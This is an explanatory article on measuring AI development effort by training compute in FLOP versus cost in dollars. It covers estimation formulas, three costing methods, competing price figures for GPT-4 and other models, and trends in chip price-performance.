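# Training cost in dollars versus FLOP as measures of AI development effort

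## What FLOP and dollars each measure

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. Two figures commonly stand for the effort involved: the number of arithmetic steps the chips carry out, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the cost of that computing in dollars. The two aren't interchangeable, because the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys changes as chips improve and their prices move. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of about 5 a year and training cost by a factor of about 3.5. At those rates, four years of growth multiplies compute by 625 and cost by about 150.

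### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the pair as two FLOP, as chipmakers' specifications usually do. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) warns against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

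There are two usual ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model itself. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token the network first computes a prediction. This "forward pass" costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A "backward pass" then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, because every layer of the network needs two sets of calculations, one for its own parameters and one to hand back to the layer before it. Two operations plus four makes six:

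training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta disclosed nearly everything needed to check this for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which is rare for a large model. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, includes that work and estimates 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

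The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Meta reached 38% to 43% on the Llama run, or roughly 400 teraFLOP/s (400 trillion operations a second) from each H100. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used.

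The estimate for the Llama run can be checked against its chip time, which Meta reports as 30.84 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, that is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% above the estimate from parameters and tokens. Lost time probably explains part of the gap, because chip-hours include the time chips spend waiting for a restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and put the useful share of training time only at "higher than 90%". Subtracting a tenth lowers the figure to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough for both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable for a quantity that grows fivefold in a year.

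Any count also depends on which computing it includes. Most published FLOP figures cover the final training run, which produces the released model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on which models fall under the EU's AI Act include somewhat more. Companies checking a model against the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must count the computing that generated any private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded, but they may leave out exploratory research and failed experiments.

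### Converting FLOP into dollars

Dividing a FLOP total by what one chip does in an hour gives chip-hours, and chip-hours have a price:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this equation to estimate the training cost of the models of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

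A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips, at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $140 million. Each chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18, useful operations an hour, so the run needs about 70 million chip-hours. It would last six months on 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used for Llama, and a month on 100,000. The cost is the same in both cases if utilization stays the same, but utilization tends to fall as clusters grow. Meta's fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384.

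The rows below all use 10^26 FLOP and change one input from the example at a time. The utilization and price ranges are those Denain and Wu assume.

| Input changed | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (40% utilization, $2, 16-bit) | 70 million | $140 million |
| Utilization of 35% | 80 million | $160 million |
| Utilization of 15% | 187 million | $374 million |
| $1.50 per chip-hour | 70 million | $105 million |
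| $3.00 per chip-hour | 70 million | $211 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic (peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s) | 35 million | $70 million |

The run costs about $560 million at 15% utilization and $3 per chip-hour, but about $120 million at 35% and $1.50. The 8-bit row shows a change in actual cost rather than an estimating error. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the European Commission tells companies to count all operations equally regardless of format. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers and keeps its chips equally busy therefore roughly halves its bill without changing its FLOP count.

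The $2 is also an assumption, because chip-hours have no single market price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that averages quotes "scattered across many venues". The price also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40%, which would raise the $140 million to $197 million.

### What outsiders know and what they guess

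Anyone can look up a chip's peak speed once the type of chip is public, and anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters. Developers choose whether to disclose the rest, and Erben and colleagues call it unusual for them to report training compute. Outsiders nearly always have to guess utilization. Epoch AI uses 30% to 50% in its database, while Denain and Wu use lower figures because MiniMax and Z.ai are assumed to have trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Outsiders have even more trouble determining what a company actually pays per chip-hour, particularly for chips it owns.

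Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for that database, gives each entry a 90% confidence band. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is labeled "Speculative" because its estimate rests on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. For a cost of $140 million, a factor of 31 would mean a range from under $5 million to over $4 billion. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute estimate can be more certain than its label suggests. When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI estimates its compute from the compute other models needed to reach similar test scores. It warns users to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute affects scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

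Dollar estimates are usually less accurate than FLOP estimates, because they inherit every error in the FLOP figure and add a guessed price. But when a developer publishes chip-hours, the dollar estimate can be more accurate. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours at $2 each come to about $62 million, without the assumed utilization rate that a FLOP estimate would need. Dollars can also be more accurate when a developer buys services from another AI company. The invoice is exact, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that the developer may have no idea how much computing its queries used.

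### How FLOP became the usual measure, and the case for dollars

The habit of tracking AI in FLOP owes much to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the May 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI named three drivers of progress: better algorithms, data and compute. It argued that the first two are hard to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". It measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the capacity of whole data centers, because it thought this number was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Its estimates, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, showed training compute doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI used the two methods described above and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. Counting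 its operations gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the hardware method gives 5.0 × 10^17, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 200 million times as large.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues then gathered estimates of this kind into a much bigger public database, which Epoch AI now maintains. Anyone studying trends in AI development had ready-made data in FLOP, but there was no comparable database of dollar costs.

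Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, January 2023) estimates the cost of the final training runs of 124 systems. Cottier wrote that FLOP is useful for understanding how capabilities develop. Comparing FLOP with test results, for instance, shows how efficiently systems turn computing into performance. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a run that uses more FLOP need not cost more. Dollars better indicate how expensive a run is in real economic terms and how much an actor is willing to spend on it. Cost and willingness to spend both bear on how fast AI will advance, to the extent that progress depends on economics, and on who will be able to afford the most powerful systems.

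The argument is sound, but Cottier's data let him apply it only in part. Little was public about actual spending, so he had to derive dollar costs from FLOP by dividing each system's training compute by the amount of compute a dollar bought at the time. He acknowledged that the resulting growth rate just combines the trends in compute and chip prices. This method converts FLOP into more informative units but provides no independent evidence of what developers spent, which would require invoices, accounts or disclosed chip-hours.

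### Four things people call "effort"

Some disagreements about AI effort arise because people use "effort" to mean different things. The narrowest meaning is the amount of arithmetic done, which FLOP measures directly, but this leaves out a lot of work. Casper and colleagues point out that training text written by people is expensive and uses no computing, while text generated by machines is cheap and uses a lot. A company that switched from human-written to machine-generated text could therefore increase its project's FLOP count while spending less.

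Resources consumed are what the run uses up, such as electricity and part of the chips' working life. The $140 million in the example is an estimate of their cost plus the margin of whoever rents out the chips.

Money put at risk is what a developer commits before it knows whether the model will be any good. It can far exceed the cost of the resources a run consumes, because chips outlast the run. If chips last two years, as Cottier assumed, the example run uses up about a quarter of their life on 16,384 chips and 4% on 100,000 chips. Both runs consume the same resources, but the second developer must buy six times as many chips. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the share chargeable to a run was much lower. The purchase price is the better measure of how much a developer is willing to stake.

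The whole research program also includes experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and staff salaries. Even without salaries, the final run can be a small part of the total. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their share of the FLOP was probably larger, because experiments tend to use less of the chips' capacity than final runs do.

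## Three ways to price a training run

The cost of a training run depends on whether the developer already owns the chips, rents them, or has to buy them first. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates all three costs for the largest models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. The study, revised in 2025, improves on Cottier's 2023 estimates by using prices for the type of chip each developer trained on.

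They began with Epoch AI's database, which then held 796 notable models, and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and fell within those dates. Of these, 41 ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, including game-playing and image-generating systems as well as language models. They also collected 142 prices for 24 types of chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

### What a run uses up

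Cottier and colleagues prefer to price a training run by its amortized cost, which is the value the hardware loses during training plus the cost of the electricity.

A chip ready for training costs about twice as much as the chip alone. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of AI chip NVIDIA makes, needs a server around it with memory and ordinary processors, and the servers need fast links to one another. Hence:

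acquisition cost per chip = price of the chip × server factor × network factor

To find the server factor, Cottier and colleagues divided the price of NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers by the price of eight separate GPUs. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100 (2016), 1.69 for the V100 (2018) and 1.66 for the A100 (2020), and they used the average of 1.64 for other chips. The network factor is 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23, because links between servers make up an estimated 19% of the cost of a cluster built to NVIDIA's reference design, and the servers make up the other 81%. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. With its share of server and network, it cost $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23, or about $30,600.

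Chips still work when a run ends, but they are worth less, because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues set the rate of depreciation equal to the rate at which GPUs' price-performance improves, 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A dollar of hardware then buys 38% more speed each year, and a chip keeps 72% of its value from one year to the next:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years between the chip's availability and the start of training)

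If training starts a year after the A100 became available, the $30,600 has shrunk to about $22,200. The run then pays for the value lost while it lasts:

hardware cost of the run ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Since 0.14 × ln 10 is 0.32, a chip is losing value at a rate of 32% a year when training begins. Dividing that loss by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 82 cents per chip-hour for the A100 in the example. The formula assumes the rate of loss stays constant, but it actually slows over time, so the formula gives a loss of 32% over a full year when the exact figure is 28%. The error is much smaller for typical runs, whose median length in the data is about 33 days. The advantage of this approximation is that it requires only chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more often than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

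Electricity is a simpler sum:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × share of rated power drawn × data-center overhead × chip-hours

Rated power here includes the chip's share of the server's power. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of rated power on average during training. Overhead for cooling and power distribution losses adds 10% in data centers run by the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere. They use the average electricity price paid by American industry in the year the model came out.

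On average, chips make up 44% of amortized cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Most of this split follows from the assumptions. Networking is always 19% of hardware cost, and the servers' share depends on the three price comparisons above. Only the energy share varies with the details of each run.

The depreciation rate has little effect on the estimated cost, though it looks like the weakest assumption because it measures progress in 32-bit arithmetic, while newer models train mostly in shorter formats. Cutting the rate to 0.10 lowers costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%. Faster depreciation makes a chip worth less when training starts but takes away a larger share of that value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel. Even a rate of 0.3, which Cottier and colleagues tried as an extreme case, raises costs by only 30%.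 Epoch AI now estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

### Renting the chips or buying them outright

The cloud-price method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price, which is hard to choose. Cottier and colleagues match each model to the cloud company its developer probably used, such as Google Cloud for Google's labs and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and take the price dated closest to when the developer would have secured the chips. They normally use the rate for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted a month. Quotes they received from several providers showed that prices are negotiable and can fall well below the published rates.

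These estimates first appeared in the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* puts the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about $4 million. According to Fortune (2024), the cloud provider Lambda suggested a similar figure, $4.6 million, when the model came out.

The third method, acquisition cost, multiplies the number of chips by the price per chip, with no depreciation. The total is 10 to 100 times the amortized cost. By the formulas above, a 33-day run uses up 2.9% of its chips' value at the start of training. If the chips had been available for a year by then, that is 2.1% of their purchase price, which is therefore nearly 50 times the run's hardware charge. For a 100-day run, the ratio is about 16.

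### Why the methods agree on growth and disagree on models

| Method | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware plus energy | 2.4× | 2.0× to 2.9× | 41 |
| Cloud price | 2.5× | 2.1× to 3.1× | 36 |
| Acquisition cost | 2.5× | 2.1× to 3.0× | 40 |

The methods give nearly the same growth rates, although cloud prices produce totals about twice as high as amortized costs on average. The growth rate also barely changes with samples of the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarized an earlier version of the results for Epoch AI's readers. That version covered 45 models and had amortized cost growing by the same 2.4× a year and cloud cost by 2.6×. The intervals are still wide in practice, since over five years, growth of 2.0× a year multiplies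 costs by 32 and growth of 2.9× multiplies them by 205.

Amortized cost and cloud cost agree on growth mostly because both multiply chip-hours by an hourly rate, and chip-hours have grown enormously while hourly rates have not. BLOOM, an open language model that the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, took 1.16 million A100-hours, and its estimated cloud cost works out to $1.71 an hour. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI prices at about $2 each. That is over 200 times as many chip-hours at a rate less than a fifth higher. BLOOM was far from the most expensive model of its year, so the comparison exaggerates how fast frontier runs grew, but it shows that the growth came mainly from chip-hours. Doubling every hourly rate would double every total without changing the growth rate.

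The hourly rate for a model depends on how old the chips were, who owned them and what deal the developer had. Cloud prices also cover the provider's buildings, idle machines and profit, so they tend to overstate the cost for a developer that owns its chips or has a private agreement. The cloud estimate is 2.5 times the amortized estimate for BLOOM and more than 6 times for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023.

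Both methods use the same chip-hours, so an error in chip-hours would carry over in full to both totals. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Acquisition cost is a slightly more independent check because it depends on the number of chips instead, but it agrees less closely. Amortized costs grew 2.4× a year and training times grew 1.2×, so acquisition costs should have grown 2× a year. The measured rate was 2.5×. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to the two figures being based on somewhat different sets of models.

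They also estimate that, for models trained on GPUs, the true amortized cost could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the figure given, mainly because chip-hours are uncertain by a factor of three. The estimates of acquisition cost are accurate to within a factor of two.

The estimates could be checked against independently reported costs for only two models, both tiny by later standards, and the results are mixed. BLOOM's final run used 37% of its project's energy, which implies a cost of about $1.2 million if the project spent its whole €3 million grant. The amortized estimate is $0.8 million and the cloud estimate is $2 million. OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, ran for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour according to its training log, for a total of $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million is 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million is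 65% too low. Neither result gives much reason to prefer amortized cost for models whose developers rented their chips.

### Five prices for GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how far apart defensible answers can be. The figures below differ by a factor of 20.

| Figure | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | What did the run use up? |
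| $79 million | The same run at cloud rental prices | What would a customer have paid to rent the computing? |
| "More than" $100 million | Unspecified | Roughly what did OpenAI say GPT-4 cost? |
| About $500 million | Purchase of the hardware, plus running costs while OpenAI developed the model | How much money did a company need to produce such a model? |
| $800 million | Purchase of the hardware | What would it have cost to buy the cluster? |

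The $40 million and $800 million figures both come from Cottier and colleagues and refer to the same cluster. The A100 came out in May 2020, and they allow 90 days for the first deliveries. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run took three months, the chips had lost 43% of their value before it began and lost 8% of the remainder during the run. That second loss comes to about $37 million, and electricity accounts for the rest of the $40 million.

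The $79 million is the cloud-price estimate in the AI Index. Stanford HAI adjusts its figures for inflation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the only one of these sources with access to the company's books, but his figure is the vaguest. When someone at an MIT event asked him whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He may have meant the final run, or he may have included experiments and salaries, which also bring the estimate by Cottier and colleagues above $100 million. His remark therefore doesn't show whether the amortized or the cloud method is more accurate.

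The half-billion figure has circulated since 2023. It treats a long rental commitment as a purchase because such a contract covers most of a chip's useful life. It includes staff, power and other running costs during development, but is still below the $800 million for hardware alone. The main reason is probably that it allows less for the equipment around the chips. It assumes that GPUs make up about 70% of a cluster's price, which adds about $6,400 of other equipment to a $15,000 A100. The factors Cottier and colleagues use add about $15,600.

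Some of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The 0.3-to-4 range puts GPT-4's amortized cost between $12 million and $160 million, which includes both the cloud figure and $100 million. The range for acquisition cost, $400 million to $1.6 billion, includes the half-billion figure. But the two ranges don't overlap, so uncertainty in the estimates doesn't explain the gap between amortized cost and acquisition cost.

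To compare the profitability of models, the relevant figure is $40 million, or $79 million if the developer rented the cluster. The $800 million figure is more useful for working out which companies could afford to train a rival, unless a cloud provider would have rented them a cluster that size for only three months.

### Google's chips have no purchase price

Google trains its models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs itself. During the years the study covers, outsiders could rent TPUs through Google Cloud but could not buy them. The calculations of amortized and acquisition cost both start from a purchase price, which TPUs lack. This affects nearly half of the data, since leaving out the models trained on TPUs reduces the sample from 41 to 22.

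Cottier and colleagues built a substitute price for TPUs from two estimates. The low one starts from a manufacturing cost of $8,665 per GPU for an H100 cluster. It scales this down by the TPU's speed relative to the H100, adjusts for the higher cost of computing when the TPU came out, and removes the server's share. For the 2021 TPU v4, which has 28% of the H100's speed, this gives about $2,200 per chip. That is probably too low, because it leaves out design costs, the fees of Google's design partner Broadcom, and the added expense of making fewer chips than NVIDIA.

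The high estimate is the price a GPU of the same speed would have sold for at the time, about $12,100 for the TPU v4. That price includes NVIDIA's profit, which Google does not pay on its own chips. The study uses the geometric mean of the low and high estimates, about $5,200 for the v4. The means for all four TPU versions are between $5,000 and $5,500.

The choice of method affects both the costs of individual models and the trend. Gemini Ultra's amortized cost is $30 million, less than GPT-4's $40 million, but its cloud cost is $192 million, more than twice GPT-4's $79 million. Using the high estimate for TPUs would roughly double Gemini Ultra's amortized cost, putting it above GPT-4's but still far below the cloud figure. Both methods may be accurate for what they measure, since Google can make a TPU for much less than it charges customers to use one.

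Without the TPU models, amortized costs grew by about 3× a year (90% CI 2.4× to 3.7×) instead of 2.4×, and the remaining models lie closer to the trend line. Part of the reason may be that the study's TPU prices stay flat while GPU prices rise. The P100 sold for about $5,700 in 2016, the V100 for $11,500 in 2018 and the A100 for $15,000 in 2020. If Google's true costs rose too, the 2.4× figure is too low. Over four years, costs multiply by 33 at the lower rate and by 81 at the higher one. The higher rate is the better starting point for forecasts about companies that buy from NVIDIA.

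### Costs that the formulas leave out

The amortized method covers servers, networking and electricity. It leaves out the data center's buildings and cooling equipment, maintenance staff, interest on loans, and the purchase of training data. Acquisition cost leaves out all of these and electricity. Cloud prices include most of these costs, because a provider has to recover them from its customers, but not the cost of training data.

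The amortized method leaves out buildings and equipment, which are a substantial expense. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. The method misses less than the remaining 40%, because that share includes networking and electricity, which it already counts.

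Interest could matter nearly as much for a large cluster. A company that borrowed $800 million at 8% a year would pay $16 million in interest over a three-month run, which is two-fifths of GPT-4's amortized cost. If it used its own profits instead, it would owe no interest but would give up whatever else the money could have earned.

### Estimates for newer models

Cost estimates are scarcer than compute estimates. Epoch AI's database now lists 3,731 models, with training compute for 1,429, training cost for 225, and hardware utilization for 63. Its cost estimates still use the amortized method and are in 2023 dollars.

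| Model | Estimated cost | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2024) | $41 million | Cloud price |
| Grok-2 (2024) | $107 million | Cloud price |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | $170 million | Cloud price |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About $6 million | Reported cost, excluding salaries, research and capital spending |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | Cloud price, and separately depreciation plus power |

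The 2024 figures come from Stanford HAI, whose $170 million estimate for Llama depends heavily on the rental price. At $2 per chip-hour, the same run comes to about $62 million, so Stanford's figure implies a price of about $5.50. Both are cloud-price estimates, but they differ by a factor of 2.7. Comparing two models' costs therefore requires checking the hourly rates as well as the method.

The reported $6 million for DeepSeek leaves out salaries, research and capital spending, as critics point out. Most of the estimates above also leave out salaries and research, so the figure can be fairly compared with the cost of other companies' final runs, but not with their total budgets.

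Epoch AI priced Grok 4, the newest model here, in two ways. Renting 246 million H100-hours at $1.90 to $2.20 each gives a median of $490 million. Adding depreciation over the length of the run to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, also gives $490 million. The electricity would cost between $25 million and $62 million. For earlier models, the cloud price was typically double the amortized cost, so the match suggests that by 2025 the cost of renting H100s had fallen close to the cost of owning them.

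Both calculations use the same 246 million chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from details about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how much more it spent on training Grok 4. Epoch AI's compute estimate gives some reason to doubt that figure. Its overview of findings puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. To do that much arithmetic in 246 million hours, the chips would have needed 57% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 38% to 43% for Llama. At 40%, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million at $2 an hour. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could also explain the difference.

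Such estimates can only be rough for the leading 2026 models because their developers have published too little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, using Epoch's amortized estimates and data up to July 2026. It finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. A tenfold rise from GPT-4's $40 million gives $400 million, close to the figure for Grok 4. The record includes only models with enough public information to price, and a secret run could have cost far more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, although much of that may have gone to serving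 customers.

Estimates of cost growth have also risen. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave the study's rate of 2.4× a year. In November 2026, the rate on its dashboard was 3.5×. Spending may not have accelerated by that much. The study covers all types of AI model since 2016 and uses a guessed chip price for Google's models, whereas the dashboard's compute trend covers only language models since 2020. A rate of 3.5× is also within the study's range for models trained on GPUs.

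## How chip prices pull dollars and FLOP apart

The training compute of a run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar bought. Growth rates therefore multiply as well:

growth in FLOP ≈ growth in cost × growth in FLOP per dollar

In Epoch AI's dashboard figures of November 2026, training cost grows 3.5× a year and AI chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, within 5% of the 5× annual growth in training compute. In orders of magnitude per year, the rates add, so 0.54 for cost plus 0.17 for chips gives 0.71, compared with 0.70 for compute. By this reckoning, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending and a quarter from more compute per dollar.

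The match is closer than the data justify. The compute rate covers frontier language models since 2020. The chip rate covers all AI chips sold since 2023, including those used to serve customers, and the dashboard doesn't give a period for the cost rate. The chip rate is also based on the price of the chip alone and its peak speed, but training costs include servers, networking and electricity, and training never reaches peak speed. The chip rate's 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, so the product could be anywhere from 4.8× to 5.8×. The cost and compute estimates also aren't independent of each other.

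The identity is still a useful check on pairs of figures. If costs grew 2.4× a year, as Cottier and colleagues found, a fivefold annual growth in compute would require each dollar to buy 2.1 times as much compute every year. Nobody has measured chip progress that fast over several years. The two rates describe different sets of models, so a forecaster shouldn't combine them.

### What a flat budget buys

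At 49% a year, the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. A developer that spent the same amount on its largest run every year could use 4.9 times as many FLOP after four years, and an outsider who followed only FLOP might conclude that the company was trying five times as hard. Likewise, the run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $28 million four years later.

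When chips are improving, growth in FLOP overstates growth in economic effort. A gap of 49% a year compounds to a factor of 54 over a decade. This also affects rules written in FLOP. In the same example, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million now and would cost under $3 million after four years. The threshold would then apply to companies with much smaller budgets, without any change in the law.

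Only developers who buy newer chips or whose chip rental prices fall get the extra computing. A company that bought H100s in 2023 and still trains on them gets the same number of operations from each chip-hour as before.

### How fast price-performance improves

The traditional way to measure price-performance is to divide each chip's listed speed by its price and fit a trend to the release dates. In 2022, Epoch AI did this for 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021, using their speeds in 32-bit arithmetic. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 33% a year. The result depended somewhat on the selection of chips:

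| Selection | GPUs | Doubling time (95% confidence interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 32-bit speed | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% |
| GPUs with a listed 16-bit speed, measured in 16-bit | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% |
| GPUs used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% |

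The faster rate for research GPUs may not reflect faster technical progress. If laboratories spent more over time on the best chips, the chips in their papers would improve faster than chips in general. Epoch AI also found no statistically significant difference between research GPUs and the full set, and settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

Earlier estimates had ranged much more widely. The Median Group, a research organization, had found a doubling time of 1.5 years in 2018. A 2019 analysis by Bergal found 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit chips that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. The 1.8-year figure used only the best chip available at each date, which left nine data points, too few in Epoch AI's view. The best-known claim is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, who spoke of a 25-fold improvement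 every five years, or a doubling about every 13 months. That claim concerns speed rather than speed per dollar, and the 2006–2021 data don't support it for either measure.

A trend across chip models gives a GPU that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that filled whole data centers. Epoch AI's newer series, the source of the 49%, corrects this by weighting each chip by the money spent on it:

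performance per dollar in a quarter = combined speed of all chips sold ÷ combined price of all chips sold

It covers 24 AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, including Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's. In constant dollars, chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than 2024's. Value improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation of chips after the H100's.

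The value of individual products changed little in that time. The H100 became 25% better value over three years, mostly because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, improved by 2% in its first year. The average rose because buyers switched to Blackwell chips, whose share of spending grew from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 20% in the fourth, 47% in the next quarter, and 79% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

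Because of the jump, the 49% figure depends heavily on how the trend is measured. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because the series stays flat for half its length and then climbs. In the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell already dominated, the improvement over the previous quarter was under 3%. A rate of 40% to 50% is reasonable for forecasts that span several chip generations, but it is close to useless for the next twelve months, because the three-year record includes stretches of 6% and of nearly 100%.

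The choice between the old rate and the new one also matters for long forecasts. Over ten years, growth of 33% a year multiplies the FLOP a dollar buys by 17, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 54. A forecaster who expects a $10 billion training run in ten years would get estimates of its FLOP that differ by a factor of three, depending on the rate.

### Which price, and paid by whom

Epoch AI uses purchase prices for the chip alone, without the server around it. For most chips it keeps one estimated price across all quarters, so it misses later discounts. These prices are suitable for measuring how quickly hardware improves, but developers that rent chips pay a different price, which can change even when the purchase price doesn't.

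SemiAnalysis' composite index of H100 rents, which gives the largest clouds the most weight, fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $4.77 in the second quarter of 2024. Renters got 39% more computing per dollar from the same chip while the purchase series was nearly flat. The middle of the price range for one-year contracts fell from about $2.98 to $2.35 an hour, which gave renters 27% more computing per dollar. Early H100 rents included a scarcity premium, which shrank as more of the chips arrived.

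Performance per dollar also depends on who buys the chip. Epoch AI includes NVIDIA's high margin in the price of its chips because customers pay it. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch prices these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e at the end of 2025 bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the GB300, NVIDIA's strongest chip in the data. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors the in-house chips, since an outside buyer would probably pay more for them.

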